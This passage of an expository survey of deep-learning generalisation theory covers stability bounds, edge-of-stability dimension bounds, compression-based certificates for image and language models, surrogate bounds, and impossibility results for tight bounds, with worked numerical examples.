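where $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity on $J$ fresh examples. To see why, split the sample into blocks of $J$ examples and replace one block. Stability limits the change in the run, and the original block is now independent of the new run, so the swapping argument works on that block. A larger $J$ lowers the first term and raises the second. With a suitable $J$, the bound in terms of the spanning tree is

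$$\beta^{1/3}\Big(4+2\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\ln(1+4L\sqrt n\,E)}\Big).$$

If $\beta$ falls as $1/n$, the bound falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times as much data shrinks it by a factor of 10. At the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$, it would shrink by a factor of about 32.

The experiments used a ViT on CIFAR-100 and GraphSage on MNIST. After ordinary training, each model trained for 500 more steps with Adam on data it had not seen before. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers replaced 50 training examples, retrained and compared the two runs on 500 held-out examples. These are the results for batches of 64:

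| Model and learning rate | Estimated $\beta$ | Largest gap in the run | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, $10^{-4}$ | 0.00047 | 10.2% | 104% |
| ViT, $10^{-5}$ | 0.00022 | 7.2% | 68% |
| GraphSage, $10^{-4}$ | 0.00026 | 5.5% | 76% |
| GraphSage, $10^{-5}$ | 0.00006 | 4.6% | 48% |

These are numerical estimates of a whole bound, which earlier work on trajectories could not offer. They come from $2\sqrt{2\ln T/J}+2J\beta$ with $T=500$, so they depend on the number of points and not on tree length or magnitude. The first row matches $J=50$. If the sample is large enough to allow $J=240$, the formula gives 68% instead of 104%.

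The figures are not guaranteed bounds on the test error. A maximum over 500 held-out examples underestimates the maximum over all possible examples, as the paper acknowledges. The bound also holds only on average over samples, and bounding the test error would require adding the training error. It covers the 500 extra steps but not the long run that produced the starting weights.

Proving that $\beta$ is small is harder than estimating it. For convex smooth losses, the paper adds up the stability of every step in the run. With $L=1$, step size 0.01, 500 steps and 50,000 examples, the sum is $\beta=0.05$, so $4\beta^{1/3}$ alone is 1.47. For non-convex losses, the paper's guarantee for SGD needs step sizes that shrink like $1/k$ at step $k$, which is not how people usually train large networks.

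### Runs that never settle

With a fixed step size $\eta$, the weights can keep moving indefinitely. If the loss curves more sharply than $2/\eta$ in some direction, each gradient step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Networks often train with their largest curvature near this value, which is called the edge of stability. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the attractor of such a run, the bounded set on which the weights end up.

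One training step multiplies small differences between weights by a factor that depends on direction, stretching some and shrinking others. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the logarithms of these factors, each at its largest value over the attractor and averaged over the random choices. The sharpness dimension is the number of directions one can include, in this order, before shrinking outweighs stretching, plus a fraction for the next direction. If the values are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the running totals are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so the dimension is $2+0.1/0.4=2.25$.

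Their bound, for a loss between 0 and 1 and any small enough radius $r$, has the form

$$2Lr+2\sqrt{\frac{4\dim\cdot\ln(1/r)}{n}}+\frac{I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{C}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The information term now stands outside the square root, so with 50,000 examples it has to be well below 224 nats. An appendix replaces it using the stability method. Tuci and colleagues stress that the dimension is smaller than the number of weights, but an informative bound needs much more than that. With $r=0.01$ and 50,000 examples, the second term is below 1 only if the dimension is below about 680. Most curvatures in a trained network are close to zero, so most directions shrink very slowly. A single direction with $\lambda_1=0.7$ would need 700 directions with $\lambda=-0.001$ to offset it, which already gives a dimension of about 700.

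In experiments with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension had the strongest rank correlation with the gap for a 12,960-weight network on MNIST. The spanning-tree length, which had done well on the transformers, was only weakly correlated, and the fractal dimension failed to predict the gap. On a network with 278,800 weights, the measures did about equally well when only one setting varied, but the sharpness dimension was best over the whole grid. Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch with three optimisers. Smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap. The largest curvature on its own had a strong negative correlation under AdamW, a variant of Adam.

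For these measurements, Tuci and colleagues used curvatures at weights near the end of training, averaged over random batches. The theorem instead uses the largest stretching factors anywhere on the attractor, and nobody has a method for finding those in a network of this size.

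## Bounds from compressing the trained model (2022–2026)

Nobody can evaluate the information term for a real training run, but the size of a file that reconstructs the trained network is easy to measure. If that file is short, the network cannot have stored much about its particular training examples. A union bound turns this idea into a computable generalisation guarantee.

### A share of δ for every description

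Before drawing the sample, we fix a program that decodes a string of bits into a predictor. No valid string may be the beginning of another, so the program can always detect where a string ends. Let $C(h)$ be the length in bits of the string for predictor $h$. If the program reads fair coin flips, it returns $h$ with probability $2^{-C(h)}$, and since it returns at most one predictor, these probabilities sum to at most 1.

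Now give predictor $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-C(h)}$ of the allowed failure probability, so that every extra bit halves the share. Hoeffding's inequality with this share, followed by the union bound, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor that has a string satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

McAllester's bound for sparse networks is the special case in which the string lists the non-zero weights. The formula is close to the PAC-Bayes bound for a posterior that puts all its probability on one predictor. The formula gives a bound for every setting of the weights, because each has some string, but the bound is small only for the few settings with short strings.

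For a gap of 0.1 with $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula allows about 1,440 bits. That is 180 characters of plain text, or one bit for every 700 weights in a million-weight network. With 1.2 million examples, the limit rises to about 34,600 bits, or 4.3 kilobytes. A tighter inequality applies to a network with no training errors, so with 50,000 examples it can use about 7,600 bits and still have a certified error of 10%.

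In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues linked a network's resistance to noise in its layers to the length of its description. Wenda Zhou and four co-authors gave the first informative bounds of this kind for ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). They trained a network in the usual way, compressed it with standard engineering tools and applied a PAC-Bayes bound to the result. The compressed network took up 358 kilobytes, and the bound on its error was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes.

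They called this bound far from tight, and estimated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a tight bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes. This is consistent with the kl inequality, which bounds the test error of such a network at about 32%.

### Training a network that compresses

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained the network to be short from the start. They wrote the weight vector as

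$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and training changes only the $k$ numbers in $w$. A fixed random seed can generate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so they belong to the decoder and cost no bits. Easy tasks need only a small $k$, and harder tasks need a larger one.

Next they rounded each number in $w$ to one of $L$ levels, and trained the levels together with $w$. Finally, arithmetic coding gave the common levels shorter codes. If the level frequencies have an entropy of $H$ bits, the whole description takes at most

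$$\lceil kH\rceil+L\,(16+\lceil\log_2k\rceil)+2\ \text{bits}.$$

With 1,000 numbers, 7 levels and an entropy of 2 bits, the string is 2,184 bits long. Stating its length adds about 22 bits. The developer may try many values of $k$ and $L$ and keep the best bound, as long as the description includes the choice, which adds only a few more bits.

The table gives their bounds on the error rate at 95% confidence. In the last column, training started from a network already trained on another dataset, and the decoder included that network.

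| Dataset | Best earlier bound | Random start | Start from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | 46.5% | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | – |

The compressed MNIST network took 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 in the earlier work, and the ImageNet network took 46.3. With 1.28 million training images, a 46.3-kilobyte description adds at most about 32 percentage points to the bound, so most of the 93.5% ImageNet bound must come from training error. Solving the kl inequality for the training error suggests that the compressed ImageNet network misclassified more than 70% of its own training images. The same calculation gives about 4% for MNIST.

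*Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, mainly objects to bounds that need a large training error in a compressed substitute. Modern networks have almost no training error, so such a bound arguably measures the compression method and not the original network. The critique also reports that the description length hardly changes as the training set grows, so the bound improves with $n$ only because the formula divides by $n$. That is still better than the norm-based bounds of 2017, some of which got worse with more data because the norms grew so fast.

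The bounds respond to the structure of the data, as an explanation of generalisation should. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, convolutional networks became much harder to compress, while fully connected networks, which don't use the layout of the image, did not. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so any network that reproduces them needs a description of about that length, which makes the square root in the bound larger than 1.

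Full-batch training gave almost the same bounds as SGD, 11.2% against 11.55% on MNIST and 75.3% against 74.7% for one network on CIFAR-10. This kind of guarantee therefore does not require the noise in SGD.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested learned priors by training a starting network on part of the sample and describing only the later changes. The bound fell to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. But the best descriptions of the later changes were nearly empty, so the networks had learned almost everything from the first part of the sample, before the theorem applied. A plain Hoeffding bound for the starting network on the remaining data matched or beat earlier published bounds with learned priors. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that only priors fixed without the data can explain generalisation.

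They also acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually predict better, and that a short description is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation.

### Documents, tokens and scale

Language models have far more training data, so they can afford longer descriptions, but their loss has no upper limit. A model that assigns probability $p$ to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next has a loss of $-\log_2p$ bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Lotfi, Finzi and others, limits the loss by mixing the prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

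$$\tilde p=(1-\alpha)\,p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

For GPT-2, a 2019 model with $V=50{,}257$, and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is at most 18.9 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. The square root term in the bound is multiplied by the range of the loss, about 19 bits.

That work treats each document-sized stretch of text as a single example, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. With 10 million documents, the model's description must fit in 10 kilobytes to keep the penalty to 1 bit per token. To approach this size, the researchers combined the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction made from two thin matrices. They obtained informative bounds for models with up to nearly a billion weights. These bounds limit the loss on new documents, but only for a badly weakened model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in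 *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe the damage to performance as substantial.

A 2024 sequel, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. For a model fixed in advance, the loss on the next token minus its expected value given the preceding text has mean zero, whatever that text is. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's result to such sequences, so $n$ becomes the number of tokens. If the 10 million documents have 1,000 tokens each, the allowance grows from 10 kilobytes to 10 megabytes. Ordinary quantisation, which stores each weight in a few bits, can then compress a model enough to give an informative bound. The paper reports such bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

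The milder compression comes with a weaker guarantee. The token bound limits the average loss when each next token is redrawn but the text before it stays as it was in the training data. It does not cover new documents, where the preceding text is also new.

It also seems to offer no reason why larger models should do better. Developers often use about 20 training tokens per weight, whatever the size of the model. At 4 bits per weight, the penalty is then

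$$19\sqrt{\frac{4\ln2}{2\cdot20}}\approx5\ \text{bits per token}$$

for a small model and a huge one alike. Marc Finzi and colleagues addressed this in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). Their inequality depends on the variance of the loss instead of only its full range. The variance falls as models improve, and larger models also lose less accuracy at the same number of bits per weight. The bound therefore gets tighter with scale although the number of weights per token stays the same. It still certifies the quantised model, on text that continues training passages.

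### Wilson's argument that nothing is mysterious

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of most of these papers, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that benign overfitting and the success of overparameterised models also occur in simple linear models, and that PAC-Bayes bounds and the union bound with unequal shares have long accounted for them. Researchers often present both phenomena as peculiar to neural networks and as a reason to rethink learning theory. Wilson thinks a learner should combine a very flexible hypothesis class with a mild preference for simple solutions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. Such a learner can represent noise but does not choose it when the data have a simpler explanation.

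The description-length bound can be small even for a network that can fit random labels, because the weight settings that memorise them have long descriptions and receive tiny shares of $\delta$.

The argument does not explain why training on photographs finds settings with short descriptions. The theorem takes the short description as given, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute it to structure in real data, which they observe but do not derive. As Ebtekar and colleagues warn, a preference for short strings helps only if the chosen code suits the problem. For ImageNet, the networks with short descriptions get most images wrong, so the bounds do not yet explain the accuracy that prompted the question.

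### Fine-tuning with checkable rewards

Compression is easier when training starts from a good model, because the description only has to cover what training changed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this to a common way of teaching language models to reason in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces answers that pass.

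Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA correction, then trained a student to imitate the teacher's token probabilities, using a correction with only 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network. They rounded these 3,984 numbers to five levels and coded them in 3,426 to 7,987 bits. Only the student's description adds to the bound, so the teacher can be as large as necessary.

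A language model samples its answers at random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues express the sampling as a fixed function of the question, the weights and random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the weights. With $n$ training questions, $g=64$ answers to each and $n_0=4{,}096$ randomly chosen questions for measuring accuracy, the student's expected accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than its measured accuracy minus

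$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt g}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n_0}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this formula gives the following penalties:

| Task | Training questions | Description (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
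| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These figures match the reported result that certified accuracy is within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy. Certified accuracy also exceeds the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, so the guarantee shows that fine-tuning taught the model something that carries over to new questions. But the 6–11% gap is measured against the student, which keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In every domain except database queries, compression lowers accuracy by another 6–11 points, so certified accuracy is further below the teacher's.

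A developer who only wants to certify the teacher could test it on 4,096 fresh questions, with one answer each, and get a margin of about 2 points at the same confidence without compressing the model.

### Has the base model seen the questions?

The proof assumes that the decoder is fixed before the sample is drawn. In this work the decoder contains the pretrained base model. The general-knowledge training set includes public question collections such as MMLU and LegalBench, and the mathematics set includes olympiad problems. If the base model's pretraining text contained some of these questions with their answers, the decoder already depended on the sample.

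The guarantee can then fail badly. Suppose a base model has memorised the answers to all the training questions and guesses on others. An empty description is enough to specify this model, and its measured accuracy is perfect, so the formula gives a guarantee of nearly 100% accuracy even though the model only guesses on new questions. The lookup table that stored every training photograph had the same problem.

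Comparing the bound with the base model's accuracy does not show whether overlap affects the result, since fine-tuning could teach a model to produce answers that it had memorised but rarely gave. Zhu and colleagues treat the base model as fixed and do not discuss overlap. A developer could restore the guarantee by using questions written after pretraining ended, though this would make $n$ smaller. The bounds that Lotfi and colleagues obtained by starting from another dataset depend on the same condition.

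### From the compressed model back to the original

Every bound so far applies to a compressed model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, argue that nothing controls how the compressed model relates to the original network, so a tight bound for one need not be informative about the other. Nagarajan and Kolter had already suggested that compression may work by removing the part of the weights that memorises the training sample.

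Bazinet and colleagues reply by measuring the relation. Let $f$ be the original network and $h$ a surrogate with a good bound. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

$$R(f)\le R(h)+P\big(f(x)\ne h(x)\big).$$

The last term does not involve the true labels, so one can estimate it on fresh unlabelled data. The number of disagreements among these examples has a binomial distribution, so exact binomial probabilities give the largest disagreement rate compatible with the count. The bound does not depend on the complexity of $f$, which can be any predictor trained in any way, as long as neither training nor the choice of $h$ used the unlabelled examples.

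They tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. These are the bounds for the original networks at 99% confidence:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
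| Trained on a subset that an algorithm picked (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |

A norm-based bound for the same two networks gave about $3\times10^{8}$% and $4\times10^{21}$%.

The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. It makes about 9 points more errors than the original network, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of images. The inequality adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so its bound on the original cannot fall below about 24% even with unlimited data. A tight bound therefore needs a surrogate nearly as accurate as the original. The surrogates also started from networks trained on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data. For CIFAR-10, the description of the later changes took about 0.03 kilobytes, and the model hardly improved after this first stage, so the bound explains little of the learning.

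The best surrogate was trained on a random subset, and its guarantee came from a test on the examples left out. The certificate for the original network therefore adds the results of two held-out tests, one of the surrogate's error and one of its disagreement with the original network. The CIFAR-10 experiments set aside about 9,000 images for measuring disagreement. If those images had labels, testing the original network on them directly would certify an error of at most about 6.5%, instead of 17.36%. Bazinet and colleagues' method is useful when unlabelled data are much easier to get than labels.

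In a second experiment, they trained surrogates to imitate two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that judge whether product reviews are positive. Each surrogate was also trained on the unlabelled reviews, so its description length entered the bound twice. The loss in this experiment cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, which is informative but close to the maximum.

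The third use bounds the difference in error rate between two models, without needing a bound for either one. Bazinet and colleagues showed that replacing each of the two language models with a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits changes the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. A company that wants to deploy a smaller copy could use this result directly.

### Certificates without compression

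Than and Phan claim to bound the error of the original network from its training data, without a surrogate. They divide the space of images into $K=200$ cells and count the number $n_i$ of training images in each cell. Their bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on these counts, $K$, the total number $n$ of training images and the confidence level. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights, they report bounds between 40% and 56% when the cells are chosen at random, and lower bounds when the cells come from a separate set of images.

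Bazinet and colleagues call Than and Phan's guarantees vacuous and point out that an earlier version of the experiments built the cells from the training set, which the theorem does not allow. In their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, random cells gave vacuous bounds, and cells built from separate data gave bounds of 86.55% and 90.58%, compared with a 90% error for guessing. The newer version of Than and Phan's paper requires cells that are independent of the training set. Its bounds are lower than those of Bazinet and colleagues, partly because it uses ImageNet, which has over 20 times as many images as MNIST or CIFAR-10.

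A more serious problem, which also affected Vashishtha's certificates, is that the penalty does not depend on the network or the labels. In Than and Phan's results with random cells, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the same ImageNet photographs with random labels, and it fitted 95.2% of them. Its certificate would be $4.8+36.65$, or about 41%, but its error on new images was 99.89%. The theorem is supposed to hold for any network, including one that depends on the sample, so it cannot be correct as stated. The proof probably goes wrong in a step that treats the network as fixed while averaging over the samples that could have produced it. Conditioning on the trained network changes the distribution of the sample, and the examples are then no longer independent.

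Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal avoid this problem by evaluating a finished model on separate data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the data activate $F$ of the $m$ features in the dictionary, there are at most $(em/F)^F$ ways to choose them, and the logarithm of this number takes the place of the description length:

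$$F\ln\frac{em}{F}.$$

The bound for the original model adds the loss of a version that uses only these features to the average difference in loss between the two. They report that the bound for GPT-2 Small becomes better than guessing with about 50,000 evaluation samples, and that Gemma-2B, which is more than ten times larger, needs fewer.

The margin over guessing is small at that point. If 10,000 of 25,000 features are active, then with 50,000 samples and a loss range of 19 bits, the penalty is about 8.3 bits per token. The bound for a model with a loss of 5 bits is then about 13.3 bits even if the autoencoder is perfect, compared with 15.6 for guessing. A plain Hoeffding bound for the frozen model would add only 0.1 bits to the loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that it would be tighter, but argue that theirs links generalisation to the sparsity of the model's internal features. However,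 their penalty accounts only for the choice of features, which was made after training ended, so the bound cannot explain why the language model learned to predict text it had not seen.

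## Limits on how tight any bound can be (2023–2026)

None of the bounds that Jiang and colleagues compared in 2019 came reliably close to the true error. Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and two co-authors later concluded in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound can be close for every algorithm and every data distribution when there are few examples relative to the size of the class.

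### Valid, non-vacuous and tight

A bound is valid if the population risk exceeds it with probability at most $\delta$, and tight if it is also only slightly higher than that risk. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% for a randomised network with a test error of 3.4% is valid and non-vacuous but not tight.

Theorists also call a bound tight when some worst case attains it. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proves that, for losses between 0 and 1, a $\beta$-uniformly stable algorithm can have a generalisation gap of order $\beta+1/\sqrt n$. This matches the best known upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so nobody can improve that upper bound much for all uniformly stable algorithms at once, but it may still be far too large for a particular network.

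The 2023 results concern closeness to the actual risk, which one can restate as an estimation problem. Let $E$ be any rule that takes the sample $S$ and the learned predictor $\hat h$ and returns a number. A hypothesis class is estimable to accuracy $\varepsilon$ if some rule $E$ satisfies

$$P_S\Big(\big|E(S,\hat h)-R(\hat h)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge1-\delta$$

for every data distribution and every algorithm that returns predictors from the class. Given such a rule, $E+\varepsilon$ is a valid bound that is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high. Conversely, subtracting $\varepsilon$ from a bound that is never more than $2\varepsilon$ too high gives an estimate accurate to $\varepsilon$. So if a class is not estimable, it has no tight bound of any kind, whatever the proof technique.

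### One sample, two possible truths

Suppose there are only four photographs, a, b, c and d, all equally likely, and the class contains all 16 ways to label them plus or minus. The sample contains a, labelled plus, and b, labelled minus. Training returns a predictor that labels a, c and d plus and b minus. Four labellings of the photographs are compatible with this sample:

| True labels of c and d | Population risk of the predictor |
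|---|---|
| plus, plus | 0 |
| plus, minus | 1/4 |
| minus, plus | 1/4 |
| minus, minus | 1/2 |

The sample and the predictor are the same in every row, so the estimate must be the same too. It is therefore off by at least 1/4 in the first row or the last.

An estimate of 1/4 would do fairly well here, and with more photographs and random true labels, the average risk would be an excellent estimate. The proof therefore needs a second kind of algorithm. Take 1,000 photographs, choose their true labels by coin flips, and draw a sample of 500 with replacement. It contains about 393 different photographs and misses about 607. Now compare two algorithms:

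- One always returns the true labelling, because its designer happened to choose it in advance. Its population risk is 0.
- The other copies the labels in the sample and flips its own coins for the missing photographs. It gets about half of those wrong, so its population risk is about 0.30.

In both cases, the predictor agrees with the sample and looks like coin flips everywhere else. The joint distribution of the sample and predictor is exactly the same for both algorithms, so the distribution of $E$ is the same as well. When $E$ is below 0.15, it is too low for the second algorithm by more than 0.15. Otherwise, it is too high for the first by at least 0.15. The estimate is therefore off by about 0.15 or more at least half the time for one of the two algorithms.

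The same argument works for any class of VC dimension $k$, because such a class can label some set of $k$ points in every possible way. A sample of at most $k/2$ examples misses at least half of these points, so the second algorithm's risk is about 1/4 or more, and no rule can estimate the risk to better than about 1/8.

The theorem covers ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 202,352 weights, far fewer than the networks in their experiments had, can fit every possible labelling of any 100,000 small colour photographs. The theorem therefore applies to this network when the training set has 50,000 images.

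### Learning well or knowing it

A developer knows which algorithm trained the network, and that it did not receive the true labels in advance. Stability bounds use this knowledge. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves that if an algorithm learns certain distributions well from few examples, no bound for that algorithm can be tight on every distribution, even if the bound may depend on the algorithm.

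Tight bounds are easy to get for an algorithm that learns nothing. If it always returns the same predictor, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Tight bounds become difficult to get when the algorithm performs well on some tasks.

One example uses parity functions on strings of $D$ bits. Each parity function has a fixed set of positions and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1. Each training example gives one linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions are in the set. If $D$ examples give independent equations, there is exactly one solution, and an algorithm that solves the equations learns the function perfectly.

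But the equations have exactly one solution whatever the labels are. If the labels are coin flips, the algorithm still finds a parity function that fits all of them, and its population risk is 1/2, like that of every other predictor. A randomly chosen parity function is as likely as coin flips to produce each possible labelling of these $D$ inputs. The risk can therefore be 0 or 1/2 for the same sample and predictor, so any estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

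The gap widens with more labels. If the bits are replaced with numbers from 0 to 10 and the label is a weighted sum of the inputs modulo 11, the risk with random labels is 10/11, so the estimate is off by at least 5/11, or about 0.45. That is barely better than always answering 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5. The bad samples are also more common, because $D$ random inputs give independent equations about 90% of the time, compared with 29% for bits. An estimation rule that is always accurate for the weighted sums is therefore badly wrong on about 90% of samples with random labels.

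An algorithm that does not favour weighted sums would avoid the problem, but it would not learn them from $D$ examples. Ten more examples would also resolve this particular ambiguity. If the labels were coin flips, the probability that any parity function fitted all $D + 10$ examples would be only about one in a thousand, so the lack of a fit would reveal them. Ten more examples would not help with a large network, because it can fit random labels on far more examples than it is trained on.

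### Which algorithms have tight bounds

Requiring a bound to be tight on every distribution, including those with random labels, may be too strict. In a sequel, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use a weaker requirement. They fix a collection of distributions, draw one at random, and require the estimate to be accurate with high probability over the draws of both the distribution and the sample.

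The problem remains even if the collection contains only parity functions, which the algorithm is good at learning. With probability 58%, the equations from $D$ random inputs leave exactly two parity functions that fit the sample. The algorithm returns one of them, and its risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. When the rarer cases with four or more candidates are included, any estimate of the risk is off by at least 1/4 on about 32% of samples.

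Gastpar and colleagues extend this to any algorithm that prefers some set of functions $\mathcal F$, meaning that it returns a member of $\mathcal F$ whenever one fits the sample. If $\mathcal F$ contains about $2^n$ functions, and any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, then any estimate is off by about 1/4 with probability at least 0.16. Each example rules out about half of the remaining functions, so after $n$ examples a wrong function often remains along with the right one.

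Gastpar and colleagues also prove that every class with a large enough VC dimension $k$ contains a troublesome set of this kind, provided $n$ is below a constant times $\sqrt k$. Any estimate for an algorithm that prefers this set is then off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. With 50,000 examples, this condition requires $k$ to be at least 2.5 billion, even ignoring the constant, while Zhao's estimate of the VC dimension of a million-weight network of sign units is of order 14 million. For such a network, $n$ lies between $\sqrt k$ and $k$, and Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens in that range. They also prove only that some troublesome set exists, and nobody has shown that SGD on a neural network prefers one.

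In the other direction, they prove that an algorithm has a tight bound if removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. For example, a model trained on 40,000 of 50,000 examples can be tested on the other 10,000, which gives its risk to within about 0.014. If removing those 10,000 examples changes the risk by at most 0.01, the same test gives the risk of a model trained on all 50,000 to within about 0.024. For a neural network, the hard part is proving that the change is this small.

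Gastpar and colleagues finish with a criterion based on variance. The sample does not fully determine which distribution in the collection produced it, so the risk of the learned predictor can still vary once the sample is known. The average of its possible values is the best estimate, and the expected squared error of that estimate is the conditional variance. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) gives the criterion as follows: tight bounds exist if and only if

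$$\mathrm{Var}\big(R(A(S))\mid S\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

When two parity functions fit the sample, this variance is 1/16, the square of 1/4. The criterion is exact, but it nearly restates the definition of estimability, and computing the variance requires knowing the collection of distributions. That may be why the group's November 2025 slides still list this as an open question: is any single quantity both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound?

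### What the theorems leave possible

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* stresses that its results are open to other interpretations. The theorems rule out a formula that is close to the truth for every predictor in a rich class on every distribution, but there could still be one that is always valid and happens to be close on natural data, such as photographs, whose labels are not random.

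Description-length bounds show how this can work. Fewer than $2^{101}$ predictors have descriptions of 100 bits or less. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs with coin-flip labels, each of these predictors matches the labels of the 393 photographs in the sample with probability $2^{-393}$, so the probability that any of them fits is below $2^{-292}$. A bound can therefore guarantee low risk for every predictor that fits the sample and has a short description, and random labels will almost never make the guarantee false. The bound is loose for other predictors, as the theorem requires. If training on real photographs produces a predictor that has a short description and fits the sample, the developer gets a good guarantee.

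The impossibility results also do not apply to loose bounds that still track the error when the training set grows or the labels are shuffled.

### Why not just use a test set?

A held-out set avoids this difficulty. Testing the predictor on fresh draws from the 1,000 photographs would quickly show whether it is wrong on none of them or on 30%. The impossibility proofs require that the algorithm could have fitted every example used in the estimate, but it could not have fitted examples that the developer kept back.

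With 10,000 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the test error is within about 0.014 of the true error rate for any network and any distribution. If the network makes few mistakes, exact binomial probabilities give a smaller margin. With 100 errors in 10,000, the true error rate is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. No bound computed from training data alone is comparably precise for a deep network.

Data held back for testing cannot be used for training. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, the test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. At that rate, training on 50,000 examples instead of 60,000 raises the error by about 8%, for example from 2% to 2.2%. This increase is small when data are plentiful. With only 200 labelled examples, however, holding back half of them estimates the error only to within 0.14.

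Theorists have other reasons for wanting a bound from training data. *Generalization in Deep Learning* lists three practical roles for generalisation theory, which Ebtekar and colleagues repeat: guarantees on the expected risk, guarantees on the gap, and insight that helps people choose models. A test set serves the first two, and people can also use it to pick the best of many finished models. But it doesn't show in advance how much data a new problem will need, or which property of a network made it generalise. The guarantee it gives is the same for a network and a decision tree with the same test error.

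### No free lunch

A bound that favours short descriptions needs a code fixed before anyone sees the data. Starting with a counting argument, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that neither data nor past experience can justify the choice of code from scratch.

Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in that range, and someone who has observed $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$ wants to predict $f(0)$. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit these observations, exactly $19^{15}$ take each possible value at 0. Without some preference among functions, the observations give no information about $f(0)$. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

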